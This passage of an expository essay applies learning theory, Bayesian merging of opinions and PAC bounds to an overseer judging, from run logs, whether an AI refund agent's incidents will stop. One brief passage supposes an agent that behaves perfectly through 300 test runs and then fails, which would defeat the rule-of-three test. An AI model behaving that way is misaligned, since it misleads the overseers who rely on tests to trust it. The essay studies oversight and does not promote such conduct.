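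The general result is an *Ockham theorem*, named after Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. It applies to any list of hypotheses with a finite mind-change bound. A method is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever it gives an answer, that answer has a higher simplicity rank than every other answer the evidence still allows.
- It abandons an answer only when the evidence refutes that answer.

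Because of the first condition, an overseer must sometimes wait. Suppose at most one incident will occur, either a wrong refund or a leaked password, and the log records that an incident has happened one run before it records which kind. During that run, the two possible answers have the same rank. An overseer who picks "wrong refund" may then have to switch to "leaked password", an extra change of mind that saying "no opinion yet" would avoid.

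The theorem does not assume that the world is simple. Kelly compares the razor to a local resident's advice to lost drivers. The resident sends them all to the motorway without knowing where any of them live, because drivers who try the back roads first are likely to end up turning round. Similarly, an overseer who says "zero" after 39 clean runs need not think that zero is probable. The reason to say it is that no other answer is sure to prevent an avoidable reversal. Simplicity ranks depend only on which answers could be proved from which logs, so redescribing the agent's behaviour in grue-like terms does not change them.

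Counting mind changes answers Salmon on *which* verdicts an overseer may give today, but not on *when* to give one. The theorem allows an overseer to say "no opinion yet" for a very long time. An overseer who does so for a million clean runs and then says "zero" is as optimal as one who says "zero" at line 1. Kelly accepts that the timing is up to the inquirer. The Encyclopedia therefore goes too far in claiming that adding the aim of stable belief turns a theory with no short-run advice into one with a complete prescription.

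Also aiming to reach the right answer as early as possible fills this gap in the three-incident example. Every optimal method either answers with the count so far or gives no answer. An overseer who always gives the count therefore settles on the truth at the last incident, or at the start if there are no incidents, and no optimal method settles earlier. When two answers tie, however, speed and stability conflict. An overseer who guesses "wrong refund" straight away may be right one run sooner but risks an extra reversal.

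### When no number limits the changes

Now suppose the overseer knows only that there will be finitely many incidents, not that there will be at most three. Answering with the count so far still settles the question in the limit, because the answer is right from the last incident onward. But no mind-change bound exists. If someone proposes a bound of 50, the adversary can force a 51st change by adding one more incident and waiting for the method to update its answer. The elimination procedure cannot start, because another incident is always possible, so no finite log can prove an exact count.

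Kelly discusses the same problem using a device that emits an unknown but finite number of particles. He shows that Ockham's razor remains the best policy even with no bound on that number. Any overseer can be made to change their answer once per incident, including one who always gives the count so far. An overseer who guesses ahead risks an additional reversal from that moment on.

For some questions, the overseer cannot set a bound on mind changes in advance, but the evidence will reveal one. Suppose incidents can come only from a batch of corrupted customer records, each of which can cause at most one incident. Nobody knows whether the batch exists or how big it is, but the log line for the first incident will record the batch's size. While the log is clean, the overseer cannot bound the number of mind changes ahead. If the first incident reveals a batch of 12 records, at most 11 more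 changes can follow. If the overseer could assume only that there would be finitely many incidents, seeing the first would not help predict how many more to expect.

Kelly credits Freivalds and Smith (1993) with an account of mind changes that covers such cases, where an overseer puts off naming a number. They use *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and ω + 1 comes after ω.

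An ordinal bound on mind changes works like a counter that the overseer must lower at every change. A counter that starts at 3 allows at most three changes. If it starts at ω, the overseer must choose a finite number to lower it to at the first change, and that number limits the remaining changes. In the example, the first incident lowers the counter from ω to 11. Starting at ω + 1 allows one change before the overseer has to choose a finite number at the next, and starting at ω + ω lets the overseer choose a finite number twice. An ordinal can be lowered only finitely many times, so in every case the changes must end.

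The counter can also help with planning. *Nonlowness independent from frequent mind changes* (2019), a paper in computability theory, constructs a set of numbers in stages and chooses the strategy at each stage based on how many mind changes remain, measured in ordinals.

Even an ordinal cannot bound the number of changes of mind when the overseer knows only that there will be finitely many incidents. If a method started with some ordinal on its counter, the adversary could keep forcing it to change its mind without ever running out of possible worlds. The counter would then have to decrease forever, which is impossible because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

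### Losing a verdict that was true

The total number of mind changes includes some that the overseer should welcome. If there will be two incidents and the overseer's verdict goes from "zero" to "one" to "two", the first change replaces one false verdict with another and the second reaches the true one. Genin and Kelly, in *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness*, argue for minimising only the *regressive* changes, in which a method abandons a true verdict for a false one.

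The million-run pessimist can make a regressive change, from a true verdict to a false one. Suppose the first incident comes at run 2,000,000. For a million runs, the pessimist correctly predicts that an incident will occur. It then switches to "never" and is wrong for almost another million runs, until the incident makes it return to its original verdict. A reliable method that abandons a true verdict must eventually return to it, so every regressive change produces a *cycle*, a return to an abandoned verdict.

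An overseer who always answers with the number of incidents so far never makes a regressive change. For example, the overseer abandons "two" only when a third incident proves it false. The guarantee holds even if the overseer knows only that the total will be finite, with no number or ordinal bounding it.

Genin and Kelly prove a second Ockham theorem, which does not require a mind-change bound. They call one answer simpler than another if the two are incompatible but the evidence would never refute the second even if the first were true. "No incidents" is simpler than "one incident" because a clean log never rules out a later incident. They prove that a reliable method that avoids cycles never gives an answer while a simpler one is still possible.

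*Realism, rhetoric, and reliability* proves this with another adversary. Suppose a method outputs "one incident" while the log is clean. The adversary continues with clean runs until the method outputs "no incidents", then adds one incident and waits until the method returns to "one incident", which completes a cycle. The same steps work for any answer that is not the simplest.

Genin and Kelly also give a rule that an overseer can follow without knowing anything about simplicity. A reliable method that never gives an answer the evidence has refuted avoids cycles if and only if it obeys the principle "No reversal, without refutation". The overseer may not replace one verdict with an incompatible one unless the log has refuted the first. The overseer may retreat to "no opinion yet", but this would count as a mind change in the total.

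For some questions, no reliable method can obey this rule. One example is the question facing the overseer who assumes that either all but finitely many runs are clean or all but finitely many are incidents. No finite log can refute either verdict. The 70% rule is reliable because it can reverse a verdict that hasn't been refuted, and an adversary can make it cycle any number of times before letting the agent settle. Asking a finer question helps to some extent. Baltag and colleagues showed that every question a method can settle in the limit has a finer version that a method can settle without cycles. Here the finer question is exactly which runs will be the exceptions. A method can answer it without cycling, but the broader verdict, "mostly clean" or "mostly incidents", can still cycle.

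Avoiding regressive changes is also less demanding than minimising the total number of changes. Suppose again that the agent either behaves well forever or turns permanently bad at some run. If an overseer predicts that the trouble will start at the next run, and is wrong a thousand times in a row, each change only replaces one false verdict with another. If the overseer eventually adopts "always clean" and keeps it until an incident, the method is reliable and makes no regressive change. An overseer minimising the total could not have made any of those thousand predictions.

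An overseer may still have good reason to care more about regressive changes. Most changes from false to true are part of learning, and no method can avoid all of them. In a regressive change, an overseer who already had the right answer may withdraw a sound agent or put a faulty one back to work, and some such decisions are hard to undo. Defeasibility theories of knowledge give philosophers a further reason to dislike these changes. According to the Encyclopedia, these theories hold that a true belief is not knowledge if learning more truths would lead the believer to give it up. The pessimist's correct prediction fails this test because a long enough series of clean runs would have overturned it.

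All these results depend on evidence that can refute an answer outright, which statistical evidence usually cannot do. Even a million tails in a row are logically consistent with a coin that has a 90% chance of heads. Statisticians worry instead about tests whose chance of giving the right verdict falls as the sample grows.

### A bound on changes sets no dates

Suppose the overseer knows that there will be at most three incidents and has seen two. The overseer will change its verdict at most once more, but that could happen at run 41, at run 9,000,000 or never. If a third incident occurs, the overseer knows that the verdict "three" is final. Until then, the overseer can't tell whether "two" is correct.

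*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) similarly distinguishes how many errors a learner makes from when it makes the last one. In its setting, a generator sees examples from an unknown language and must produce new strings that belong to it. Suppose two candidate languages share exactly *n* strings. The generator can safely produce these shared strings until they run out. At step *n* + 1 it has to pick a string that belongs to only one of the languages, and an adversary can then reveal that the other was the right one. The generator makes only one mistake, but it can come arbitrarily late because *n* has no upper limit.

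With a finite list of *N* candidate languages, one algorithm can make at most log₂ *N* mistakes and also have the earliest possible guarantee on when its last mistake occurs. With an infinite list, these two aims conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues have an algorithm whose number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the true language's position on the list, but it converges later than previous algorithms. They prove that for any algorithm with the earlier convergence guarantee, the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to that position.

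## The Bayesian case: opinions merge as evidence accumulates

No method can settle, in every possible world, whether the refund agent's incidents will eventually stop. A Bayesian overseer asks only for success with probability one. By that standard, the overseer can expect to reach the truth about any claim that the complete log would decide, including this one about the incidents. The overseer can also expect to eventually agree with other overseers who read the same log, as long as their starting beliefs are compatible.

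A Bayesian overseer starts with a *prior*, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the possible worlds. When a new line arrives, the overseer updates by *conditioning*, which means discarding the worlds that conflict with the line and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they again total 1. The new probability of a claim is the old probability that the claim and the evidence are both true, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Suppose an overseer gives 0.5 to "the agent never fails" and 0.5 to "it fails at random on half its runs". A clean first run then has probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and seeing one raises the probability of "never fails" from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or two thirds.

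### Three overseers read one log

Overseers A, B and C are watching the refund agent. A gives a prior of 0.5 to "it never fails", B gives 0.01 and C gives 0. Each spreads the remaining probability evenly over all failure rates between 0 and 1, and assumes that runs fail independently at the same rate.

With an even spread, the probability of *n* clean runs in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). We can model this by drawing the failure rate at random between 0 and 1, then drawing another number the same way for each run. A run has an incident if its number is below the rate. All *n* runs are therefore clean only if the rate is the smallest of the *n* + 1 numbers, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

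After 1,000 clean runs, A's probability for "never fails" is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,001), or about 0.999. For B, replacing the two 0.5s with 0.01 and 0.99 gives 0.91. C's probability stays at 0, because conditioning cannot raise a probability of zero.

| Overseer | Prior for "never fails" | "Never fails" after 1,000 clean runs | "The next 1,000 runs will be clean" | "The next run will be clean" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
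| A | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.999999 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.955 | 0.9999 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.999 |

All three would give almost the same odds on run 1,001. For the next thousand runs, A is nearly certain that nothing will go wrong, while C puts the chance of that at about half. After seeing the log, C thinks the failure rate is probably around one in a thousand or lower. But C is still sure the rate is above zero, and so expects with certainty that an incident will eventually happen.

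### Convergence to the truth

The first theorem goes back to the mathematician Paul Lévy in the 1930s. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a version in 1982 for claims written in a formal language that includes arithmetic. As Nielsen and Stewart state it in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, a Bayesian assigns probability 1 to her probability for a claim approaching 1 if the claim is true, and 0 if it is false, as the evidence grows. The claim can be any combination of statements about single runs using "and", "or" and "not", even an infinite one if the statements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The complete log must also determine whether the claim is true, which rules out claims about misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the log.

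Overseer A illustrates why the theorem holds. Take the claim that there will be only finitely many incidents. A thinks that an agent with any failure rate above zero will have incidents forever, so for A this claim is true only if the agent never fails. "The first 4,999 runs are clean" is a good stand-in for it. The two differ only if a fallible agent gets through 4,999 runs without an incident, and A gives that a probability of 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 0.0001. Every claim the theorem covers can be approximated in this way, as closely as the overseer likes, by a claim about finitely many runs.

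Once line 4,999 has arrived, A knows whether the stand-in is true. If the stand-in has the same truth value as the original claim, A's probability for the claim is off by at most A's current probability that the two differ. A Bayesian's probability today is the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, so A's probability that the two differ behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. In the same way, a probability that starts at 0.0001 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 0.01. So before the log begins, A can be about 99% sure of staying within 0.01 of the truth from run 4,999 onward. Longer stand-ins shrink both the 0.01 margin and the 1% risk towards zero.

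This argument works however complicated the claim is. It applies even to "the long-run error rate is exactly 1%", which no method can verify or refute, even in the limit, without further assumptions. How can a Bayesian succeed where the adversary defeats every method?

The adversary does defeat A, for example with a log that has one incident and then stays clean forever. The incidents have stopped, but A's probability that they would stop fell to 0 at the incident and stays there. An overseer's *failure set* for a claim is the set of worlds in which the overseer's probabilities do not converge to the truth about that claim. A's failure set here contains every world with at least one incident but only finitely many. The theorem still holds because A gave this set a probability of zero.

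Changing the prior changes which worlds the overseer fails in, but every prior fails in some. The worlds with finitely many incidents can be numbered, so a fourth overseer could give each of them positive probability and converge to the truth in all of them. But the adversary could then wait until the overseer's probability that the incidents will stop passes 0.9, add an incident, and repeat. In the resulting world the incidents never stop, yet the overseer's probability that they will stop keeps rising above 0.9. The overseer gave that world probability zero as well. Clark Glymour complained in 1980 that the theorem shows only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that a rational Bayesian will find it. Gordon Belot has since argued that this certainty is a defect.

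### Why two overseers come to agree

People who distrust Bayesian methods usually object that reasonable people can start from different priors. The standard reply is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it as showing that rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree once they share enough data. In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage described this merging of opinions as "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'".

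The theorem measures the distance between two overseers' opinions as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single claim. The distance is 0 if they agree on everything and 1 if they disagree completely about some claim. "Not too opinionated" means *absolute continuity*, which requires the first overseer to give probability zero to every claim that the second gives probability zero. If this holds, the first overseer believes with probability one that the distance will shrink to zero. If it holds in both directions, both overseers believe this.

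A and B meet the condition in both directions, since each gives some probability to "never fails" and they spread the rest in the same way. As long as the log is clean, the distance between them is the gap between their probabilities for "never fails". It starts at 0.49 and grows at first. After nine clean runs, A's probability is 0.91 and B's is 0.09. After 39, the length of the log this morning, they are 0.98 and 0.29. The distance falls to 0.089 after 1,000 clean runs and drops below 0.01 after about 9,700. A single incident would end the disagreement, because both would discard "never fails" and would then have identical opinions about everything else.

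QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem by following the ratio of overseer A's probability for the log so far to overseer B's. After 1,000 clean runs, this ratio is about 45.5. Under B's probabilities, the ratio is another fair game, so B expects it to settle down. Absolute continuity makes A certain that it settles at a finite value above zero.

The proof then shows that the distance equals the average amount by which B expects the ratio still to move, divided by twice the ratio's present value. In the example, the ratio has two possible outcomes. If the agent never fails, which B now gives probability 0.91, the ratio rises from 45.5 to 50. If an incident occurs, which B gives probability 0.09, it falls to about 0.5 and stays there. The average move is 0.91 × 4.5 + 0.09 × 45, or about 8.1, and dividing by 91 gives 0.089, the same distance as before. As the ratio settles,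 the distance shrinks toward zero and the overseers' predictions converge. The general proof has to allow for a small chance of an enormous late jump, so it caps the final ratio at some large number and applies Lévy's theorem separately to the parts below and above the cap.

In *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, Stewart and Nielsen recount a theorem of Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld that extends the result from two observers to any finite number who all give probability zero to the same claims. The opinions of these observers merge at a common pace, and so do those of everyone whose opinion is a weighted average of theirs.

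### Strong and weak merging

A and C do not meet the condition in both directions, because C gives probability zero to "never fails" and A does not. The ratio of A's probability for a clean log to C's is 501 after 1,000 runs and grows linearly with the number of runs. The distance between A and C approaches 1, because A becomes more confident of a claim that C considers certainly false.

Yet the table shows the overseers nearly agreeing about the next run. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns *strong merging*, in which the overseers come to agree on every claim at once, including claims about the whole infinite future. *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) also studies *weak merging*, in which the overseers need only come to agree on what will happen over the next *k* runs, for each fixed number *k*. Kalai and Lehrer studied it because they wanted to know when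 players in endless games and traders in changing economies would reach an equilibrium.

A and C merge weakly in every possible world. If an incident occurs, they agree completely from then on. If none does, both become confident that the next *k* runs will be clean, whatever *k* is. After a million clean runs, for example, C gives probability 0.999 to another thousand. But *k* has to stay fixed as the log grows. After *n* clean runs, C gives only about one half to another *n*, so if the overseers ask about a period as long as the one they have already watched, the gap between A's and C's probabilities never closes. This matters once agents take on very long tasks.

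Weak merging is also easier to get. Lehrer and Smorodinsky's *Compatible Measures and Merging* gives many examples in which near-term forecasts converge, at all but a vanishing share of times, although absolute continuity fails. One sufficient condition is that the second observer's probabilities be spread around the first's. C meets this condition with respect to "never fails" because C gives some probability to every range of failure rates just above zero, however narrow.

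Two observers can nearly agree about the near future while still disagreeing substantially about the whole future. QuantEcon simulated two observers of a coin, one expecting heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, with neither ruling out any rate in between. The coin's true rate was 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differed by only about 0.011, but the distance between their forecasts for the whole future was still 0.23. In a second simulation, QuantEcon drew 80 different rates from the first observer's prior. After 2,000 tosses, the average distance was still 0.30, and in the five streams where agreement was slowest, the coin came up heads less than 0.4% of the time. If heads represent incidents, these streams correspond to the agents an overseer would most want, and the observer who initially expected frequent incidents takes longest to accept their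 low incident rates.

These two observers merge strongly with each other but do not merge strongly with the truth. Suppose a third observer knows that the rate is exactly 65%. The first two give probability zero to any exact figure, so their distance from the third stays at 1 forever, even as their forecasts for the next toss approach 65%. Two overseers who agree on everything may therefore share a mistake about the long run.

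### Consensus or polarisation

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what an overseer should expect when absolute continuity holds only in part. They still require that if the first overseer considers a finite log possible, the second does too, which is true of A, B and C.

A's prior is an even mixture of C's opinion and certainty that the agent never fails, a possibility C rules out. The share of A's prior that C can match, here 0.5, is the *degree of absolute continuity* of A with respect to C. By Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, A must give probability 0.5 to merging with C and 0.5 to *polarising*, which means that the distance between their opinions approaches 1. A must give zero probability to any other outcome, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or going up and down forever.

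The proof treats A's prior as a coin toss between two parts. If the toss selects the part that C can match, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies and A's and C's opinions merge. If it selects the other part, A becomes sure of something to which C will always give probability zero. For B the degree is 0.99, so B gives polarising only a 1% chance. C, however, is certain that its opinions and A's will merge, because A gives some probability to every event that C considers possible. C therefore expects an incident to change A's mind.

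Nielsen and Stewart think this undermines the idea that disagreement after long study of the same evidence must be somebody's fault. They deny that reason requires absolute continuity. Absolute continuity is a relation between two opinions, so a rule requiring it would have to specify whose opinion sets the standard, and no single prior can give positive probability to each of the uncountably many infinite logs. It is also a poor measure of how far apart people are. Priors of 0.99 and 0.01 for the same claim are compatible with it, but 0.000001 and 0 are not. The philosopher John Earman suggested that assigning zero probability to the same claims might be part of what makes a group a scientific community, but Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make agreement true by definition.

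Their case is persuasive for overseers like A and C. An engineer may reasonably hold that every real system has some failure rate, while a colleague who has seen a proof of the agent's code may reasonably allow that it might have none. The longer the agent runs without failing, the more they will disagree about whether it will ever fail, but they can still make nearly the same decision about tomorrow's runs. Two overseers who are certain of failure rates of 1% and 2% are worse off, because they never change their minds and will always disagree about the next run.

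C's disagreement with A is permanent because C gives "never fails" zero probability. C could remedy this by giving it even a tiny one. An overseer who starts with a prior of one in a million reaches even odds after about a million clean runs, and expects their opinions to merge with A's.

### Observers who can compute their probabilities

The theorems so far allow priors that nobody could calculate. In *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, Zaffora Blando considers observers whose probability for every finite log can be computed by a program to any accuracy. Instead of requiring absolute continuity, she asks which streams look typical.

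A stream is *algorithmically random* for an observer if it passes every test in some class of tests that programs can carry out, where each test checks for a pattern to which the observer gives probability zero. For someone who expects a fair coin, a random stream must have heads half the time in the long run and satisfy many other statistical laws, though each toss is unpredictable. In one standard definition, due to Per Martin-Löf, a test is a series of warnings. A program lists the finite logs that set off each warning, and the observer gives the *n*th warning a probability of at most 1 in 2ⁿ. A stream that sets off every warning fails the test and so is not random.

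The all-clean stream fails such a test for C. If the *n*th warning goes off when the first 2ⁿ runs are all clean, C gives that warning a probability of 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the all-clean stream sets off every warning. The same stream is random for A, because A gives it probability 0.5 and warnings whose probabilities shrink toward zero cannot all go off on it.

Zaffora Blando proves that if every stream that is random for one computable observer is also random for another, the first is certain to merge strongly with the second. The proof relies on absolute continuity. If that failed, some claim would have probability zero for the second observer and more than, say, 0.1 for the first. A program could then search for finite lists of logs that are less and less probable for the second observer, while each list still has a probability above 0.1 for the first. These lists would form a test for the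 second observer. The streams that fail it would have a probability of at least 0.1 for the first observer, so some of them would be random for the first but not for the second, which contradicts the assumption.

The result holds for nearly all the usual definitions of randomness. The exception is the weakest definition, which requires only that a stream satisfy every verifiable claim that a program can specify and that the observer gives probability one. A stream can meet this requirement and still violate the law of large numbers. Two observers can agree on which streams are random in this sense and still not merge strongly. Zaffora Blando left open whether they must merge weakly.

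Overseers still need absolute continuity, since every kind of agreement about randomness that guarantees strong merging also implies it. But thinking in terms of randomness gives a more concrete description of what they have to share. The opinions of A and C diverge because one of them would find an endless clean log unremarkable and the other would consider it a freak event.

### When the marks are uncertain

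Conditioning treats each line of the log as certain. A checker that is sometimes wrong may justify only a probability of 0.95 that run 1 was clean. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases averages the results of conditioning on each possibility, weighted by its probability. A would give "never fails" a probability of two thirds if run 1 was clean and zero if it was not, so A's new probability is 0.95 × 2/3 + 0.05 × 0, or about 0.63.

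Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, found that whether opinions are guaranteed to merge on uncertain evidence depends on whether that evidence is "solid" or "fluid". Solid evidence leads both overseers to the same new probabilities for the marks, as when both accept the checker's 0.95. Their opinions then merge, given absolute continuity and two further conditions from Stewart and Nielsen. The first is that each overseer's current probabilities equal the average of those they expect to hold later, and the second is that the probabilities of claims that began as very unlikely don't grow without limit. With fluid evidence, each overseer's reading of a mark depends on their prior beliefs. For example, a trusting overseer might read an ambiguous transcript as 98% likely to be clean, while a suspicious one reads it as 60%. Merging is then no longer guaranteed,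 and Huttegger expects lasting disagreement between rational people in many such cases. Overseers who want to agree therefore have a reason to decide how to score ambiguous runs before they see any.

### Forecasters who may be bluffing

Both theorems also assume *countable additivity*, the rule that if a claim is made up of infinitely many separate cases that can be numbered, its probability is the sum of the cases' probabilities. This rule allows claims about finite logs to approximate claims about the whole infinite record. Savage's axioms for rational choice do not include it. Without it, an overseer could give every finite log the same probability as C does and still be certain that the incidents will eventually stop. No evidence could favour either opinion over the other. Someone who began with an even mixture of the two would never merge with either, despite being compatible with both.

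*Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) connects this failure to the practical problem of testing a self-declared expert. A tester asks the expert for probabilities about an endless stream of observations and wants a test that an honest expert will very probably pass. If the expert may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, someone who knows nothing can choose among opinions at random in a way that makes passing very likely, whatever the stream is. Some tests rule out this strategy if the expert may announce only opinions that merge with every compatible one.

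In one such test, the tester picks a single infinite log in advance. The expert fails if the real log matches the tester's log for so long that the expert's announced opinion gave the match a probability below 5%. An honest expert expects to fail at most 5% of the time. A bluffer who chooses among finitely many opinions is sure to fail if the match lasts long enough, but the real log will usually depart from the tester's log early, and then the bluffer passes. An overseer who asks an AI system for forecasts can therefore use a test that bluffing cannot defeat in principle, but the test may never expose a bluff.

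## The case for guarantees with a deadline

Suppose the shop's owner must decide by Friday whether the refund agent may approve refunds of up to $10,000. Learning theorists and Bayesians both promise that the overseer will eventually reach the truth, but neither group promises that this will happen by Friday. The third view is that an overseer with a deadline should ask only for guarantees that hold after a stated amount of evidence.

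The slogan "In the long run we are all dead" comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes's *A Tract on Monetary Reform* (1923), as Lay recalls in *Keynes In The Long Run*. Keynes was criticizing economists who could say only where prices would settle once a disturbance had passed. He was not telling anyone to live for the moment, as Equitable Growth's *A note on Niall Ferguson* points out.

Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, similarly complains that learning theorists can tell a traveller boarding an aircraft only that the theory of aerodynamics behind its design came from a method that will eventually lead to the truth, not that there is good reason to believe the theory. Strevens also compares a method that finds the truth quickly in almost every world but never finds it in a few with one that always finds it but very slowly. Learning theorists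 tend to prefer the slow method, but an overseer with a deadline has reason to prefer the quick one.

### Why "never" has no deadline

Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, gives the two standards definitions that differ only in the order of two phrases. *Pointwise convergence*, another name for settling a claim in the limit, means that for every possible world, there is an amount of evidence after which the method is always right. *Uniform convergence* means that there is an amount of evidence after which, for every possible world, the method is always right, so the same amount has to work for all of them.

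No method converges uniformly on the claim "There will never be an incident." Suppose someone proposes a deadline of 300 runs. An agent that never fails and an agent that first fails at run 301 produce the same record over those 300 runs. The method must give both the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. The same argument applies to any other number of runs. An overseer who insists on a deadline must therefore accept a guarantee that is weaker in some other respect.

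The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) which concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, credits the paper with changing the course of several scientific disciplines. Valiant's model, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, gives up certainty and perfect accuracy. The learner must find a rule that errs on at most a small fraction ε of new cases, and must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ allows for unlucky samples, and ε allows for rare cases that the sample missed. The overseer chooses both figures and calculates how many examples are enough.

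Gilbert Harman introduced philosophers to this standard in lectures that became *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), written with Sanjeev Kulkarni. *Statistical learning theory as a framework for the philosophy of induction* (Harman and Kulkarni, 2011) presents the wider theory as an alternative to both learning in the limit and Bayesianism.

### The rule of three

The simplest guarantee of this kind applies to one agent with a clean record. Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of an incident, whatever happened on the other runs. Then *n* runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overseer wants the largest *p* for which a clean record still has at least a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so this largest *p* is about 3/*n*.

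The *rule of three* gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs. The 39 clean lines in this morning's log support a bound of about 7.7%.

| Claim about the agent | Clean runs needed | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| It fails on fewer than 1 run in 100 | 300 | About 7 hours |
| It fails on fewer than 1 run in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| It fails on fewer than 1 run in a million | 3,000,000 | Over 8 years |
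| It never fails | No number is enough | No time is enough |

The 95% is the test's minimum chance of catching an agent that fails on 1% of runs or more. Such an agent has at most a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without an incident, and the overseer needs no prior to know this. But this doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose a shop tests 1,000 agents, of which 990 fail on 1% of runs and 10 never fail. About 49 of the faulty agents will pass, as will all 10 good ones.

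The overseer must also fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every incident and waits for 300 clean runs in a row will eventually pass any agent that is not certain to fail. An agent that fails on 1% of runs passes after about 1,900 runs on average. One remedy is to halve the permitted risk of passing such an agent at each attempt, allowing 2.5% on the first, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then requires 368 clean runs, and each later attempt requires about 69 more than the one before. Genin and Kelly use a similar device to limit the total risk for someone who indefinitely repeats a test after every observation.

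### Choosing among many rules

PAC learning extends this reasoning to overseers who want to pick a rule as well as test an agent. Suppose an overseer has 1,000 candidate rules for predicting which refund requests the agent will mishandle, and plans to keep one that makes no mistakes on the sample. With so many candidates, a bad rule could easily pass this test by luck.

A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of requests has a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, and so below e^(−ε*n*), of handling *n* random examples without a mistake. With *N* candidates, the chance that any bad rule does this is less than *N* × e^(−ε*n*). To keep that chance below δ, the overseer needs (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. For 1,000 candidates, an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk, that is 991 examples. A single candidate needs 300, which is the rule of three again, so a thousand times as many candidates only about triples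 the number of examples.

When there are infinitely many candidates, the overseer needs another measure of how varied they are. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) explain Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's measure in a review of *Reliable Reasoning*. A class of rules *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of dividing the cases into "yes" and "no", some rule in the class divides them that way. The *VC dimension* of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, rules of the form "the agent mishandles every refund above a certain amount" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can flag a $20 refund and clear a $50 one.

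If the VC dimension is finite, the overseer can calculate how many examples are needed to make it as likely as desired that the best-fitting rule is almost as accurate as any in the class. If it is infinite, no number of examples gives this guarantee. A class can have an infinite VC dimension even if it has few adjustable parameters. Strevens gives the example of the family of sine curves, which has only two.

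But without prior knowledge, an overseer can be sure that a class of rules includes a nearly optimal one only if the class has infinite VC dimension. For such classes, Harman and Kulkarni offer a method whose expected error approaches the lowest possible as data accumulates, with no limit on how much data this takes. So their theory also gives only a long-run guarantee when the overseer assumes too little.

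### What a deadline costs

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Suppose the 300 clean runs came from 10 customers with 30 requests each, and whether the agent misbehaves depends only on the customer. The overseer then has only 10 independent trials, which show that the agent misbehaves with fewer than about 26% of customers. The rule also assumes that the chance of an incident stays the same across runs, which excludes an agent that behaves perfectly for 300 runs and fails on every later one. Such an agent would be certain to pass the test.

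The test conditions must also match the conditions of use, which can change when someone acts on the result. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson describe a rule that accurately predicts lung cancer from nicotine-stained clothes. The rule would stop working if the government introduced a laundry policy, because cleaner clothes would not prevent cancer. Similarly, if the shop lets the agent approve large refunds after 300 clean runs on small ones, the agent will face different requests and perhaps more determined fraudsters, which the 1% bound does not cover.

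Finally, the overseer has to accept a guarantee that failures are rare rather than one that rules them out. An agent that fails on just under 1% of runs satisfies the 1% bound, but it has about a 95% chance of at least one incident in the next 300 runs. If a single leaked password could ruin the shop, that bound gives the overseer little assurance.

### A statistical version of reliability in the limit

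Lin agrees that inquirers should aim for uniform convergence when they can achieve it. When they can't, Lin says they should look for the highest standard that some method can meet. For the question of whether all ravens are black, Lin proposes pointwise convergence by a method that never abandons a true verdict. This standard rules out the million-run pessimist, so a long-run standard can still restrict what an overseer may conclude by a deadline.

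Learning theorists have also adapted their standard to chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says a method *identifies the truth in chance* if, for every possible failure rate, its probability of giving the right answer approaches 100% as the sample grows. An overseer could meet this standard by saying "the failure rate is zero" until the first incident and "it is above zero" afterwards. If the rate is zero, the overseer is always right. If it is some *p* above zero, the overseer is right from the first incident on, which by the rule of three has a 95% chance of happening within about 3/*p* runs. That is about 3,000 runs for a rate of one in a thousand and three million for one in a million. Each failure rate above zero therefore has a deadline, but no single deadline works for all of them, because the number of runs needed grows without limit as the rate gets closer to zero.

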